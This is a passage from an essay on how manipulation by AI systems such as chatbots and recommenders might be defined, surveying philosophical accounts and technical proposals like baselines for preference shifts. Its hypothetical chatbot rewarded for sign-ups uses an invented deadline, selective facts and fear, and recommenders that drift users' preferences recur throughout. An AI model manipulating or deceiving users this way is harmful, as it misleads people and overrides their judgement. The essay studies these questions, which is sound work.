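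The value choice is in the word "faulty". Whether a belief is faulty is largely a factual question, since a smoker who thinks that enrolment closes tonight is wrong, but whether an emotion is faulty depends on contestable judgments, such as how much fear smoking deserves. "Bypassed" has the same problems here as in the philosophical accounts that use it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad. It includes frightening images of smoking's effects, and perhaps also sad stories, jokes that depend on a momentary false belief, and plot twists. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong, and say that for safety purposes they would rather know about all these behaviours, even the beneficial ones. This breadth makes sense for a monitoring tool that flags cases for people to review, but less sense for a training target, which would discourage jokes too.

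Deception has proved easier to formalise. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides an exchange into time steps. At each step the AI system sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the system, if the action is a rational response to the belief under some model of decision-making, and if the belief conflicts with what the system itself believes. This definition doesn't require intent either. It uses the word "rational" only to establish that the belief explains the action, so the choice of model is largely technical. The definition is workable because it relies on a mismatch between the receiver's belief and the system's. A frightening but true story can manipulate someone without producing that mismatch, so recent definitions of manipulation still need another criterion. Akbulut and colleagues (2026) also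 say that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", and they describe it as "deliberately" subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, which reintroduces intent.

### Harm and the choice of baseline

Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. People disagree about what makes someone better off, and even measuring how much a system has changed someone requires a baseline.

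The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, so any significant change counts against the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject this baseline because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as when a news feed keeps its readers informed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes "natural preference shifts" as a better baseline. Ideally, these are the changes users would undergo if they had access to all content, could process it, and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers substitute users who see randomly chosen items. They then score the items a user chose under the real recommender twice, once by the preferences the user developed and once by the preferences the same user would have had under the random feed.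 A larger gap between the two scores makes the recommender more suspect.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences its users ended up with, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. When the researchers added both baselines to the training objective, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 respectively. Users enjoyed the items somewhat less at the time, but the items suited their initial and natural preferences far better. This shows that engineers can train against a baseline once they have one, but not that the random feed is the right baseline. The researchers had also built the simulation so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded.

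Substituting a random feed for the well-informed user involves a value choice. A random feed has no strategy, but it reflects the platform's catalogue. If most of the videos favour one party, a random selection will too, and the resulting drift in users' preferences will count as natural. The ideal of the well-informed user is also contestable, because it is a view about how preferences ought to form. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that the design choices hide this, and ask what happens if users' natural shifts would make them more left-wing, right-wing or polarised.

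They also list several possible meanings of "without the recommender": no platform at all, posts in order of time, random posts, or a competitor's system. The choice can change the size of the measured influence and even its sign. Suppose researchers measure users' hostility towards supporters of the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. After six months with a platform's recommender, the average user scores 60. All the numbers are invented:

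| Baseline | Hostility under the baseline | Hostility with the recommender | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Chronological feed | 57 | 60 | +3 |
| Rival's feed | 68 | 60 | −8 |

A critic can correctly say that the recommender raised hostility by 10 points, and the company can correctly say that it lowered hostility by 8, because they are using different baselines. Estimating that users would score 57 with a chronological feed is technical work, and two analysts with opposite politics should get the same figure. But each baseline suits a different question. Comparing the recommender with no platform measures the effect of everything people see there, including their friends' posts. Comparing it with a chronological feed isolates the effect of ranking, and comparing it with the rival's feed shows what might happen if users switched.

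Choosing one of these baselines as the test for manipulation means deciding what the company must answer for, which is as contestable as the choice of baseline in Nozick's case of the slave owner. The rival's feed is an especially lenient standard, because a recommender would look better every time its competitors got worse. Researchers could avoid choosing by publishing all three figures, which would often be the most honest course, but a regulator who has to say whether the company manipulated its users would still have to choose.

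### Protecting a delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues use a baseline to remove an incentive rather than to measure an effect. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs might be an example. During training, the system is scored on the reward its action would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, so it gets no reward for changing the delicate part.

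They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

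In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines for users' preferences: what a random feed would produce, a small assumed drift, and no change at all. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully harming accuracy. The choice of baseline seems closer to a technical matter here than in the hostility example. Any baseline that the system's own actions can't affect will remove the incentive, even if it poorly predicts how people would have changed.

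People can disagree about what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues assumed that it is "untoward" to try to influence users' preferences but fine to build their loyalty to the platform through good service. They therefore protected preferences but not loyalty, which changed about as fast as before. Someone worried about compulsive use of social media would want to protect loyalty too. The method allows this but gives no reason to prefer either choice.

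Removing the incentive also does not prevent side effects. Even a random feed caused some drift in the simulation, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a system may radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Somebody still has to take up the "unenviable task" to decide whether such drift is acceptable.

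### Counting all intentional influence

One could avoid choosing which states to protect by protecting all of them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report a conservative proposal that classifies all intentional influence on people as manipulation, whether or not it does harm (they cite Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, as well as Evans and Kasirzadeh). Given a definition of intent, this rule needs no baseline for harm and no list of delicate states. It comes closer to being neutral in use than the other technical proposals.

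Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this definition would condemn systems whose whole purpose is to influence people. For example, a program that learns how to order mathematics exercises so that students do better has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. In a causal influence diagram, an arrow would run from the exercises to the student's knowledge, and another from that knowledge to the test score. The recommender's diagram has the same pattern, running from posts to opinions to clicks, so the shape of the graph can't be used to distinguish teaching from polarising. People can also ask for influence, for example by telling a recommender that they want to learn more mathematics.

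If the strict rule is treated as only a precaution, with exceptions for tutors, as a defender might propose, then the exceptions determine what counts as manipulation. The rule is also not neutral in the sense of being acceptable to people on all sides, since few teachers would agree that successful teaching is manipulation.

### A boundary around the person

Another proposal, developed mainly on the online forum LessWrong, is to derive the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence from the structure of living things. A cell has a membrane that controls what gets in, and perhaps a mind has something similar. *agent membranes and causal distance* describes the goal of treating such boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch argues that respect for boundaries is a better basis for agreement than most preferences, because it can be expressed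 in terms everyone can check, such as information and causation.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the outside doesn't help you predict the inside any better. Critch divides the world into the environment, the organism's interior, a passive boundary (roughly, its perceptions) and an active boundary (its actions). "Infiltration" is the amount of information the environment provides about the organism's next inner state and actions, beyond what its present interior and boundary provide. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* then defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Unilateral mind control would be a violation, but light that reaches the brain through the eyes is not.

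This definition contains no value terms, but it seems to miss ordinary manipulation altogether. A false deadline on a screen and the balanced statistics both reach the smoker through the eyes, so neither counts as infiltration. One commenter on the post remarks that knowing attackers can only come in through the expected entrance doesn't help very much.

Critch's account of harmless crossings suggests a possible repair: manipulation might be influence that violates the target's "decision rule". In his account, two single-celled organisms can open their membranes to exchange DNA without violating each other's boundaries, provided that each follows its own decision rule in opening up. But Critch defines a decision rule by how well it predicts what the organism does, not by how good its decisions are. If the smoker predictably hurries when told that time is short, then hurrying is part of the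 smoker's decision rule, and the false deadline doesn't violate it. To count the false deadline as manipulation, one would have to use the rule that the smoker ought to follow or would approve of, and people could disagree about which rule that is.

It is also unclear who should draw the boundary. The post on Markov blankets suggests that an AI system might find it through causal discovery, which infers causes from data. The post also acknowledges that real boundaries leak, as when viruses enter the body, so someone has to decide how much leakage to tolerate. A commenter argued that the line between a person and the environment is subjective and that people should draw it to fit human values. The post's author replied that it isn't "straightforwardly" subjective. The author is probably right about skin, where setting the tolerance is mostly a technical matter, but the mind is a harder case.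 If someone has relied for years on an AI assistant to remember things and plan the day, it is debatable whether the assistant's prompts come from outside, and a company that sells assistants might prefer a boundary that counts them as internal.

### The smoker's four messages again

Suppose the health chatbot is rewarded for sign-ups. It then has a control incentive over the smoker's beliefs or feelings whichever message it sends, so the strict rule counts all four messages, including the balanced statistics, as manipulation if the chatbot sends them intentionally. The boundary proposal, without the repair, counts none of them. All four messages benefit the chatbot if they work, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition the balanced statistics aren't manipulative because they work through the smoker's reasoning. The false deadline is manipulative because it produces a false belief. The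 frightening story probably counts too, since Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition covers frightening images of smoking. The selected facts count only if a lopsided picture made of true beliefs is a "faulty mental state". Measured influence depends on the baseline. Compared with silence, even the balanced statistics may change the smoker's mind a good deal. If the balanced statistics are the baseline, their influence is zero, and the other three messages are measured by how far they move the smoker from where a fair summary would have led.

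## Defining manipulation by standards of good reasoning

Kenton and colleagues needed the word "faulty" in their definition for language agents, and some such word may be unavoidable. In one example, Janice cancels a trip to New York because her father, Mike, makes her feel so guilty about frightening her parents. Suppose she had instead been planning to drive home drunk, and Mike had said much the same things in the same tone until she felt just as guilty and handed over the car keys. Many people would call the first case manipulation, but few would say the same of the second. Yet in both cases Janice can see what her father is doing, he presses equally hard, and the guilt affects her in the same way. The difference seems to be that so much guilt is appropriate for a plan to drive drunk but not for a trip to New York.

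Similar pairs are easy to construct for belief, attention and choice. A fire alarm makes people believe there is a fire through the same mental process whether or not there is one. A lawyer who keeps returning to one fact may direct the jury's attention towards the central issue or away from it. Egging a friend on can help her do what she has already decided is best, or get her to abandon it. A definition that mentions only psychological mechanisms has to classify both cases in each pair the same way. To distinguish them, it must include a standard for what people should believe, attend to, feel or choose.

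This is the best argument that every workable definition depends on a normative standard, if a workable definition must agree with most people about clear cases. The strict rule that counts all intentional influence as manipulation needs no such standard, but only because it isn't required to match those judgments.

Giving up on a definition doesn't help much either. Cohen thinks manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble one another in various ways but share no essential feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's list of features includes exploiting the target's psychological vulnerabilities and departing from what we would expect in the situation. But somebody has to decide which traits are vulnerabilities, and "expect" is as ambiguous here as it was in Nozick's account of threats.

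### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, built a theory on standards of this kind. Noggle pictures belief, desire and emotion as three psychological levers that a manipulator operates. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers further from the ideal than they already are.

The ideal for beliefs includes truth, so lying is manipulative. It also includes relevance, meaning that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to their situation. A red herring can therefore be manipulative even if it is true, and so can an omission. Noggle's example of an omission is a charity that collects money for a good cause but doesn't mention that a very high percentage goes on overheads, including large salaries.

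Desires should follow the person's own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, he is trying to make Christ want something other than what Christ thinks best, even though he isn't lying about the hunger or the bread. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Suppose, for example, that Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should, though he hasn't changed Gretel's beliefs, since she already knew what he wanted.

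On this theory, whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction, so no technique is manipulative in itself. Describing starving children vividly, so that someone gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is not manipulation. A therapist can also use conditioning without manipulating a patient, if it gives the patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what is worth doing. This is a problem for evaluators who count cues in a chatbot's messages, as Akbulut and colleagues did. An automated judge can recognise an appeal to fear, but the wording alone won't show whether the appeal moves the user's fear towards the right level or past it.

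Claudia Mills, whose work influenced Noggle, proposed a narrower account in 1995, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This account fits misleading political speeches, but Noggle points out that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. A person who sulks, for example, isn't arguing for anything. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for democratic persuasion that rule out appealing to reasons the speaker doesn't accept or emotions the speaker doesn't share. Every emotional appeal by a chatbot that feels nothing would violate these conditions, including one that a grieving user might welcome.

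A theory of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a trickery account, still has trouble explaining how open pressure can be manipulative. If Irving tells Tonya that he will be unpleasant to live with unless she gives up her plan, she may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) proposes that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. Tonya gives in to stop the unpleasantness now, even though she thinks she should stick to her plan. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) develops this into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The mistake may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion or weakness of will.

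Tonya might instead judge calmly that her plan doesn't justify enduring a month of Irving's bad temper. She then makes no obvious mistake in giving in, because Irving really has made refusing worse for her. The Mistake Account implies that either he hasn't manipulated her or she misjudged how much his temper should matter. Both answers are awkward, since emotional blackmail is a stock example of manipulation, and many of its victims know exactly what would happen if they refused. Cohen also doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. The dispute continues in *Manipulation*, where De Marco and Davies (2026) introduce an exchange of papers between Noggle and Cohen, with commentaries by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

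### Whose standard?

Noggle conceded in 1996 that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and that no procedure determines which facts are relevant to a decision. He also doubted that an objective standard for fitting emotions exists, which left the target's standard and the influencer's as the remaining options.

The target's standard would excuse some manipulators. Noggle adapts a case in which two rivals have dinner with the person they both hope to win over. One rival mentions a new finding in the other's field, knowing it will set off a long and tedious speech about work. The target may be grateful for such relevant news. Noggle therefore prefers the influencer's standard, under which influencers act manipulatively if they try to move someone away from what they themselves regard as that person's ideal condition.

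He gives two reasons. The first is that lying works the same way, since someone who asserts what they think is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. The second is that forbidding manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are doing it, whereas they can usually tell whether they are trying to lead someone astray.

This choice makes the 1996 account surprisingly neutral in use. Two evaluators who disagree about how guilty Janice should feel can still agree about how guilty Mike thinks she should feel, at least if he is honest with them. If he sincerely believes that a good daughter would be this upset, he is counselling her, though perhaps badly. Noggle endorses similar verdicts that many readers find hard to accept. On his account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fears are justified. Neither is an advertiser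 who sincerely believes in a non-rational advertisement. Noggle says we should criticise them for other faults, just as we don't call someone a liar for honestly preaching that the earth is flat.

Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard instead. Anne Barnhill, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standard applies. An objective standard can count the racist as a manipulator, but whoever applies it must know which emotions are fitting. For guilt, that means knowing what is wrong. The encyclopedia suggests that if Tonya prefers to do something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it. Whether he manipulates her would then depend on a moral judgment about her plan.

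This is less circular than defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because the moral judgement is about what Tonya means to do, not how Irving influences her. When she plans to drive drunk, nobody will notice that the definition needs a moral judgement. But suppose someone asks a chatbot for a veal recipe, and it describes the calf's short life so movingly that the user feels guilty and cooks lentils. Even if people agreed on the definition and on every fact about the conversation, those who think eating veal is seriously wrong could say that the guilt was fitting, while those who see nothing wrong with it could say that the chatbot manipulated the user.

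Under the influencer's standard, the veal case depends on what the chatbot itself thinks about veal. If the system has no view, Noggle's 1996 account implies that it can't act manipulatively. If it does have something like a view, its developer probably trained it to, and a company could train a model to be convinced that the company's products are good and so advertise them sincerely. Judging the company's intentions instead works when the company planned the influence, but not when the system picked up the habit in training without anyone wanting it to.

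The test is hard to apply even when the influencer is human. To find out whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making Jones angry, one must know how angry Smith thinks Jones is, how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that encouraging people to examine their own intentions would be better than setting up a system of blame or punishment. That may be good advice for friends and couples, but a regulator or safety evaluator can do very little with it.

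### Which reasons?

Several philosophers focus on a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than on particular mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes three versions. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". Moti Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if the target reasons perfectly well. Massimo Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

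These views avoid the problem with "bypassing" because they recognise that a manipulator can use someone's reasoning and still interfere with it, as the ticket seller did by sending the businessman to the wrong platform. Gorin's version also covers the politician who gives good environmental arguments without caring whether they are good. Renzo's clause about wrong reasons extends his view to cases where people are manipulated but still do the right thing. If a smoker has good reason to take a course but enrols because of an invented deadline, Renzo can say that the smoker did the right thing for a reason that didn't exist.

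According to the encyclopedia, these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders choose what kind of reasons they mean, such as objective, subjective, moral or prudential ones. Janice's trip shows why the choice matters. If moral reasons count and children owe their parents some peace of mind, Mike is drawing her attention to a real reason for staying at home. If only prudential reasons count (reasons concerning her own good), her parents' fear matters only so far as it affects her, and Mike is making it seem far more important than it is. If her reasons depend on what she cares about, the judgment of Mike depends on how much she cares about her parents' feelings. If they depend on the objective facts about danger, judging him requires the crime and accident figures for New York.

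The subjective option looks the most neutral because it relies only on Janice's own values. It works well when those values are settled and the influence concerns how to pursue them, but badly when the influence changes the values themselves. The post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which discusses AI systems that avoid manipulating people, describes human goals as "under-determined and manipulable", so it is hard to find a principled line between changing someone's goals by good advice and changing them by manipulation. If Mike's weekend of warnings made Janice into someone who puts family first, then he showed her a good reason by her new values but led her astray by her old ones. Choosing which of these values to apply is another judgement about proper influence.

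Defining an influence as manipulative only if it interferes with every kind of reason would avoid choosing among them, but it would excuse nearly everything, because a manipulator can usually find some reason that the influence served. Defining it as manipulative if it interferes with even one kind would count some honest influence as manipulation. For example, an honest appeal to someone's conscience may lead them to neglect their own interests.

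### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk had argued in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence, and *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) describes it as negligence in revealing reasons to others. Manipulators choose a method because it will get the other person to believe, feel or want something, not because it will show that person a reason. They need not have any view about what is good for the target. Klenk compares manipulation to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who intends to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Iago plans his campaign against Othello with great care, but he is negligent in Klenk's sense because he cares about Othello's reasons only as a way to produce the behaviour he wants.

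This approach suits generative AI because carelessness can be a feature of how a system came to behave as it does. If a company trains a chatbot on sign-ups alone, the training reinforces whichever messages win sign-ups, whether or not those messages give users good reasons. An evaluator can call the resulting messages careless without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions. The evaluator could also train a copy of the system to give users relevant reasons, then compare the two sets of messages. If they differ a great deal, the original system's messages probably reflect what wins sign-ups more than what informs users.

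The carelessness view also reduces the problem of deciding which reasons count. Training that rewards only clicks isn't designed to reveal moral, prudential or any other kind of reasons, so people who disagree about what a good reason is can agree that such training is careless. Of the definitions built on standards of reasoning, this one seems the most useful for the systems that worry people most, those trained only to hold attention or to sell.

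The agreement does not hold for other systems. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on people's ratings of how helpful its answers are. The raters will sometimes reward an answer because it explains something well and sometimes because it flatters them. Whether this training aims at revealing reasons depends on what the raters were supposed to reward and on whether that is a reasonable idea of helpfulness, so we again have to decide what counts as a good reason. If a model is trained only to predict text, its training doesn't aim at revealing reasons, so on a strict reading everything it writes, even a correct proof, is careless.

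Klenk's carelessness criterion also counts too much human behaviour as manipulation, including smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for an interview, which people do because it works. Klenk could reply that ordinary politeness doesn't aim at an effect in the relevant way, but that is hard to believe when someone buys a suit to make a good impression at an interview.

Klenk distinguishes being manipulated from acting manipulatively and gives a separate account of it. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. This allows for manipulated beliefs that are true. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could rightly complain about how he came to believe that she was. If a bad dream had convinced him, his fate would have been tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Iago had been an android, Othello's position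 would have been the same, so the account applies to technology whether or not it has a mind.

This solves the problem of machine intentions, because the evaluator no longer has to know what the influencer was thinking. But the evaluator must now know what people are entitled to and when a system has violated those entitlements, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a neutral definition. Klenk's entitlements include being told the truth and being treated with dignity. Even people who all favour dignity are likely to disagree about what it requires if they disagree about advertising or about what a company owes its customers.

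### Exploited biases

Defining manipulation as "exploiting biases" requires a standard of rationality. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add the exploitation of "decision-making vulnerabilities" to their hidden-influence definition, and Noggle lists biases among the psychological levers that manipulators use. This sounds like the most scientific of the usual criteria, because psychologists can measure how people respond to different wordings, orders and defaults. But calling a response a bias also implies that people shouldn't respond that way, which is a judgment about how they ought to reason.

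One standard comes from probability theory and the theory of rational choice. Judgements should obey the laws of probability, and choices shouldn't change when somebody describes the same options differently. If an operation has a 10% death rate, then

$$P(\text{survival}) = 1 - P(\text{death}) = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

so a patient who accepts the operation on hearing "90% survival" but would have refused it on hearing "10% deaths" is inconsistent. This standard is precise and hardly depends on anyone's morals. But it shows only that at least one of the two choices is mistaken, and doesn't say which. A surgeon who talks about survival and one who talks about deaths both take advantage of the same inconsistency. To say that one of them is leading the patient astray, an evaluator needs a view about what the patient should choose, or would choose after understanding both descriptions.

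The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended another standard for a rule of thumb, which is how well it works in the environment where people use it. Patients might follow the rule that a doctor who describes an operation in terms of survival is probably recommending it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that surgeons would choose the operation for themselves in 85 of every 100 cases they describe in terms of survival, but in only 30 of every 100 they describe in terms of deaths. The wording is then useful evidence of what the surgeon would choose, so the rule is sensible for patients who can't assess the medical evidence themselves. A surgeon who mentions survival while sincerely recommending the operation exploits no bias, but one who mentions it to fill a quota makes a good rule give a bad result.

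Both surgeons exploit a framing effect by the consistency standard, but only the one with the quota misleads the patient by Gigerenzer's. A defender of probability theory could reply that the surgeon's wording is evidence, and that a patient who takes it into account doesn't violate the laws of probability. This is a good reply, but then measuring a framing effect is no longer enough to prove a bias, because someone also has to decide what the patient could reasonably infer from the wording.

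Chatbots make the choice of standard more pressing. Among people, a fluent and detailed answer is some evidence that the speaker knows the subject, so trusting such answers is often sensible. A language model can be fluent about almost anything, including things it gets wrong. A user who trusts it too much might be biased, or might be applying a good rule where it no longer works. The measurements would be the same under either description, but the first suggests educating users and the second suggests changing the system.

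Some defenders of nudges argue that framing can't be manipulative when some frame is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either survival or deaths first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with a story about Jones, who is going to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones could have avoided that bump even though some bumping was inevitable, so the story shows that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence. It leaves open which deliberate frames are objectionable, because nearly everyone agrees that the rival should have been left on the train, while people may disagree about what a patient or a diner ought to choose.

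The problem is worse for biases about time, such as the tendency Noggle mentions to prefer a lesser good that is available immediately. A smoker who lights another cigarette may be giving in to that tendency, or may value the pleasure more than the expected loss of health. A formal result shows that behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a preference. An anti-smoking campaigner will be tempted to call the smoker's choice a bias, while a tobacco company will be tempted to call it a preference.

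### Norms that nearly everyone shares

None of this shows that a norm-laden definition must be contestable. Its defenders can point out that people with very different values share many norms of reasoning. Opponents in the abortion debate, for example, agree that inventing a medical statistic is misleading. They disagree about many facts, but they agree that facts matter and mostly agree on how to check them. Even liars depend on the norm of truth, since a lie works only on people who are trying to believe what is true. A definition that relied on this norm alone would not be strictly neutral, but few people would have reason to reject it as partisan.

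The reply is strongest for the norms of truth and consistency. It is also strong for the norm against weakness of will, which compares what people choose with what they themselves judge best and so doesn't bring in anyone else's values. Finding out what they judge best may be difficult, but that is mostly a factual question.

People can usually agree on which facts are relevant to a decision once they agree on its purpose. Noggle describes Jack, who reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job so that her anxiety will make it easier to bully her over whose family to visit for the holidays. Noggle treats her job as irrelevant to that decision, but the risk of losing a salary is relevant if one family lives much further away and the fares are expensive. Asking what Jill is trying to decide will often settle such a disagreement easily. Disagreements about relevance are harder to resolve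 when people dispute the purpose itself, as when one person thinks of a vote as a way to protect the voter's own income and another thinks of it as a duty to the poor.

Judgments about which emotions are fitting are even more contestable, though not all of them are. How frightened someone should be depends partly on how likely the harm is, which is a factual question, and partly on how bad it would be, which isn't entirely factual. Whether someone should feel guilty depends more directly on moral views, as does whether moral reasons should count for more than prudential ones.

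The same division applies to the smoker's four messages. The balanced statistics cause no mistake and hide no relevant fact, so only the carelessness view could count them as manipulation, and only if the chatbot sends them purely because they win sign-ups. The false deadline violates the norm of truth, and almost every account here condemns it, although the influencer's standard does so only if someone responsible for the message knew the deadline was invented. The selected facts violate the norm of relevance, much as the charity's appeal does. Most people would agree that someone choosing a course should hear how many people start smoking again, and that someone taking advice should know if the adviser earns a fee. People disagree more about the frightening story. If the smoker knows the risks but has never really felt them, the story may bring their fear closer to the right level, like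 the description of the starving children. If the smoker is already frightened enough, the story makes them too frightened. Deciding which is true requires a view about how frightened a smoker should be.

A developer could therefore build a fairly uncontroversial definition from the shared norms alone. It would cover the invented deadline, the undisclosed fee, and pressure that makes people act against their own judgement. But it would leave out many guilt trips and much emotional blackmail, in which the target believes nothing false and may think that giving in is for the best. The hidden-influence definition also missed these open forms of influence. To include them, the developer would have to say how much guilt or sympathy a situation deserves, and people's answers depend on their values.

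## Defining manipulation by the person's own interests and judgement

If people disagree about how much guilt a situation deserves, a developer could leave the question to the person who feels guilty. A chatbot that talks users out of cooking veal would then be manipulating those who would object to what it did, but not those who would thank it, and the developer would not have to take a position on veal. The political theorist Robert Goodin used a condition of this kind in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test consists of two questions, whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it.

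What people want can differ from what is good for them, so basing a definition on one rather than the other can change what qualifies as manipulation. Anne Barnhill's definition uses what is good for them.

### Harm to interests

Barnhill agrees with Noggle that manipulators make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. She adds that they do so in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the particular case. Under this added condition, some innocent influence doesn't count as manipulation. For example, a coach who tells a nervous runner that she looks stronger than she really does gives her a false belief, but such encouragement usually helps runners.

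To say what "typically" happens, someone has to choose which cases to count. Frightening stories about smoking may usually benefit the people who hear them, but frightening stories from companies with something to sell may not. If a chatbot tells smokers frightening stories and earns a fee for every smoker it signs up to a course, its stories belong to both groups.

The condition also depends on what makes a life go well. Most philosophical theories of welfare say that it is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain goods, such as friendship and achievement, whether or not one wants or enjoys them. Suppose Owen wants above all to finish a novel, although writing makes him miserable. A chatbot makes him feel far too guilty about neglecting his friends, so he abandons the novel and spends happy evenings with them. If welfare is pleasure, he is better off, and Barnhill's condition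 suggests that the chatbot didn't manipulate him. If welfare is getting what one wants, he is worse off, and it probably did. If welfare is having certain goods, the answer depends on whether friendship ranks above achievement. Evaluators could therefore agree on everything that happened to Owen and still disagree about whether the chatbot manipulated him.

If experts choose the theory, accusations of manipulation can become a way of overruling ordinary people's choices in the name of their autonomy. *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, describes many marketing practices as manipulative. In a complaint mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire suggests that Akerlof and Shiller do this because consumers make choices the two economists consider irrational.

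Definitions that require harm face a more basic problem, which is that manipulation can benefit its target. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving stops her with a manipulative tactic. This benefits her on any plausible theory of welfare, so if manipulation had to harm its target, he would not have manipulated her. Yet many people would think it better if he had found another way to help, which is hard to explain if his method was no different from honest advice. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's explanation is that even someone who manipulates you towards your own goal is not treating you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

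Barnhill can still count Irving's tactic as manipulation, because she requires only that influence of that type usually works against people's interests. But this makes harm only a rough guide to which tactics to suspect. Harm alone can't identify manipulation, because honest advice can also do harm, as when a careful adviser recommends an investment that then collapses.

### Consent beforehand

Suppose that when Tonya left her partner, she told Irving to say whatever it took if she ever wavered. His guilt trip now looks quite different, although its wording and its effect on her welfare haven't changed. This suggests using the person's approval as the standard instead of her interests.

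In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose using people's meta-preferences to address manipulation by recommender systems. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about what changes their preferences. They may welcome a change that comes from study but resent the same change when it comes from an advertisement.

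Ashton and Franklin use this to criticise technical methods that remove a recommender's incentive to change its users or penalise it for "unnatural" changes, because some users want the change. A recommender that gradually taught the researcher to enjoy mushrooms would be helping, and causal analysis alone cannot distinguish that help from an imposition. They suggest that a system that can predict its effects should ask users first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. Asking first would also permit the mathematics tutor that the strict rule forbids, since the student has agreed to the influence.

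However, it is not always obvious which preferences count. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. A smoker may want a cigarette now, want to save money this month, and want to be a person who doesn't smoke. Ashton and Franklin would give more weight to the higher-level preferences, which tend to be more stable. But a preference can be stable without deserving more weight. Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may stay ashamed of it for life, and it isn't clear that a chatbot should favour that shame over the person's wish for the pleasure.

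Prior preferences can also block growth. A man who dislikes immigrants, and wants to go on disliking them, might ask a chatbot about crime, get accurate figures, and lose his dislike over several weeks. He never consented to this change and would have refused it, so a test based on prior consent counts the accurate figures as manipulation. Kanwal and Tran recognise a similar limit in their own proposal, which measures a system's influence against how people would have developed without the system. They say this standard is inadequate where people's existing course already involves discrimination, addiction or violence.

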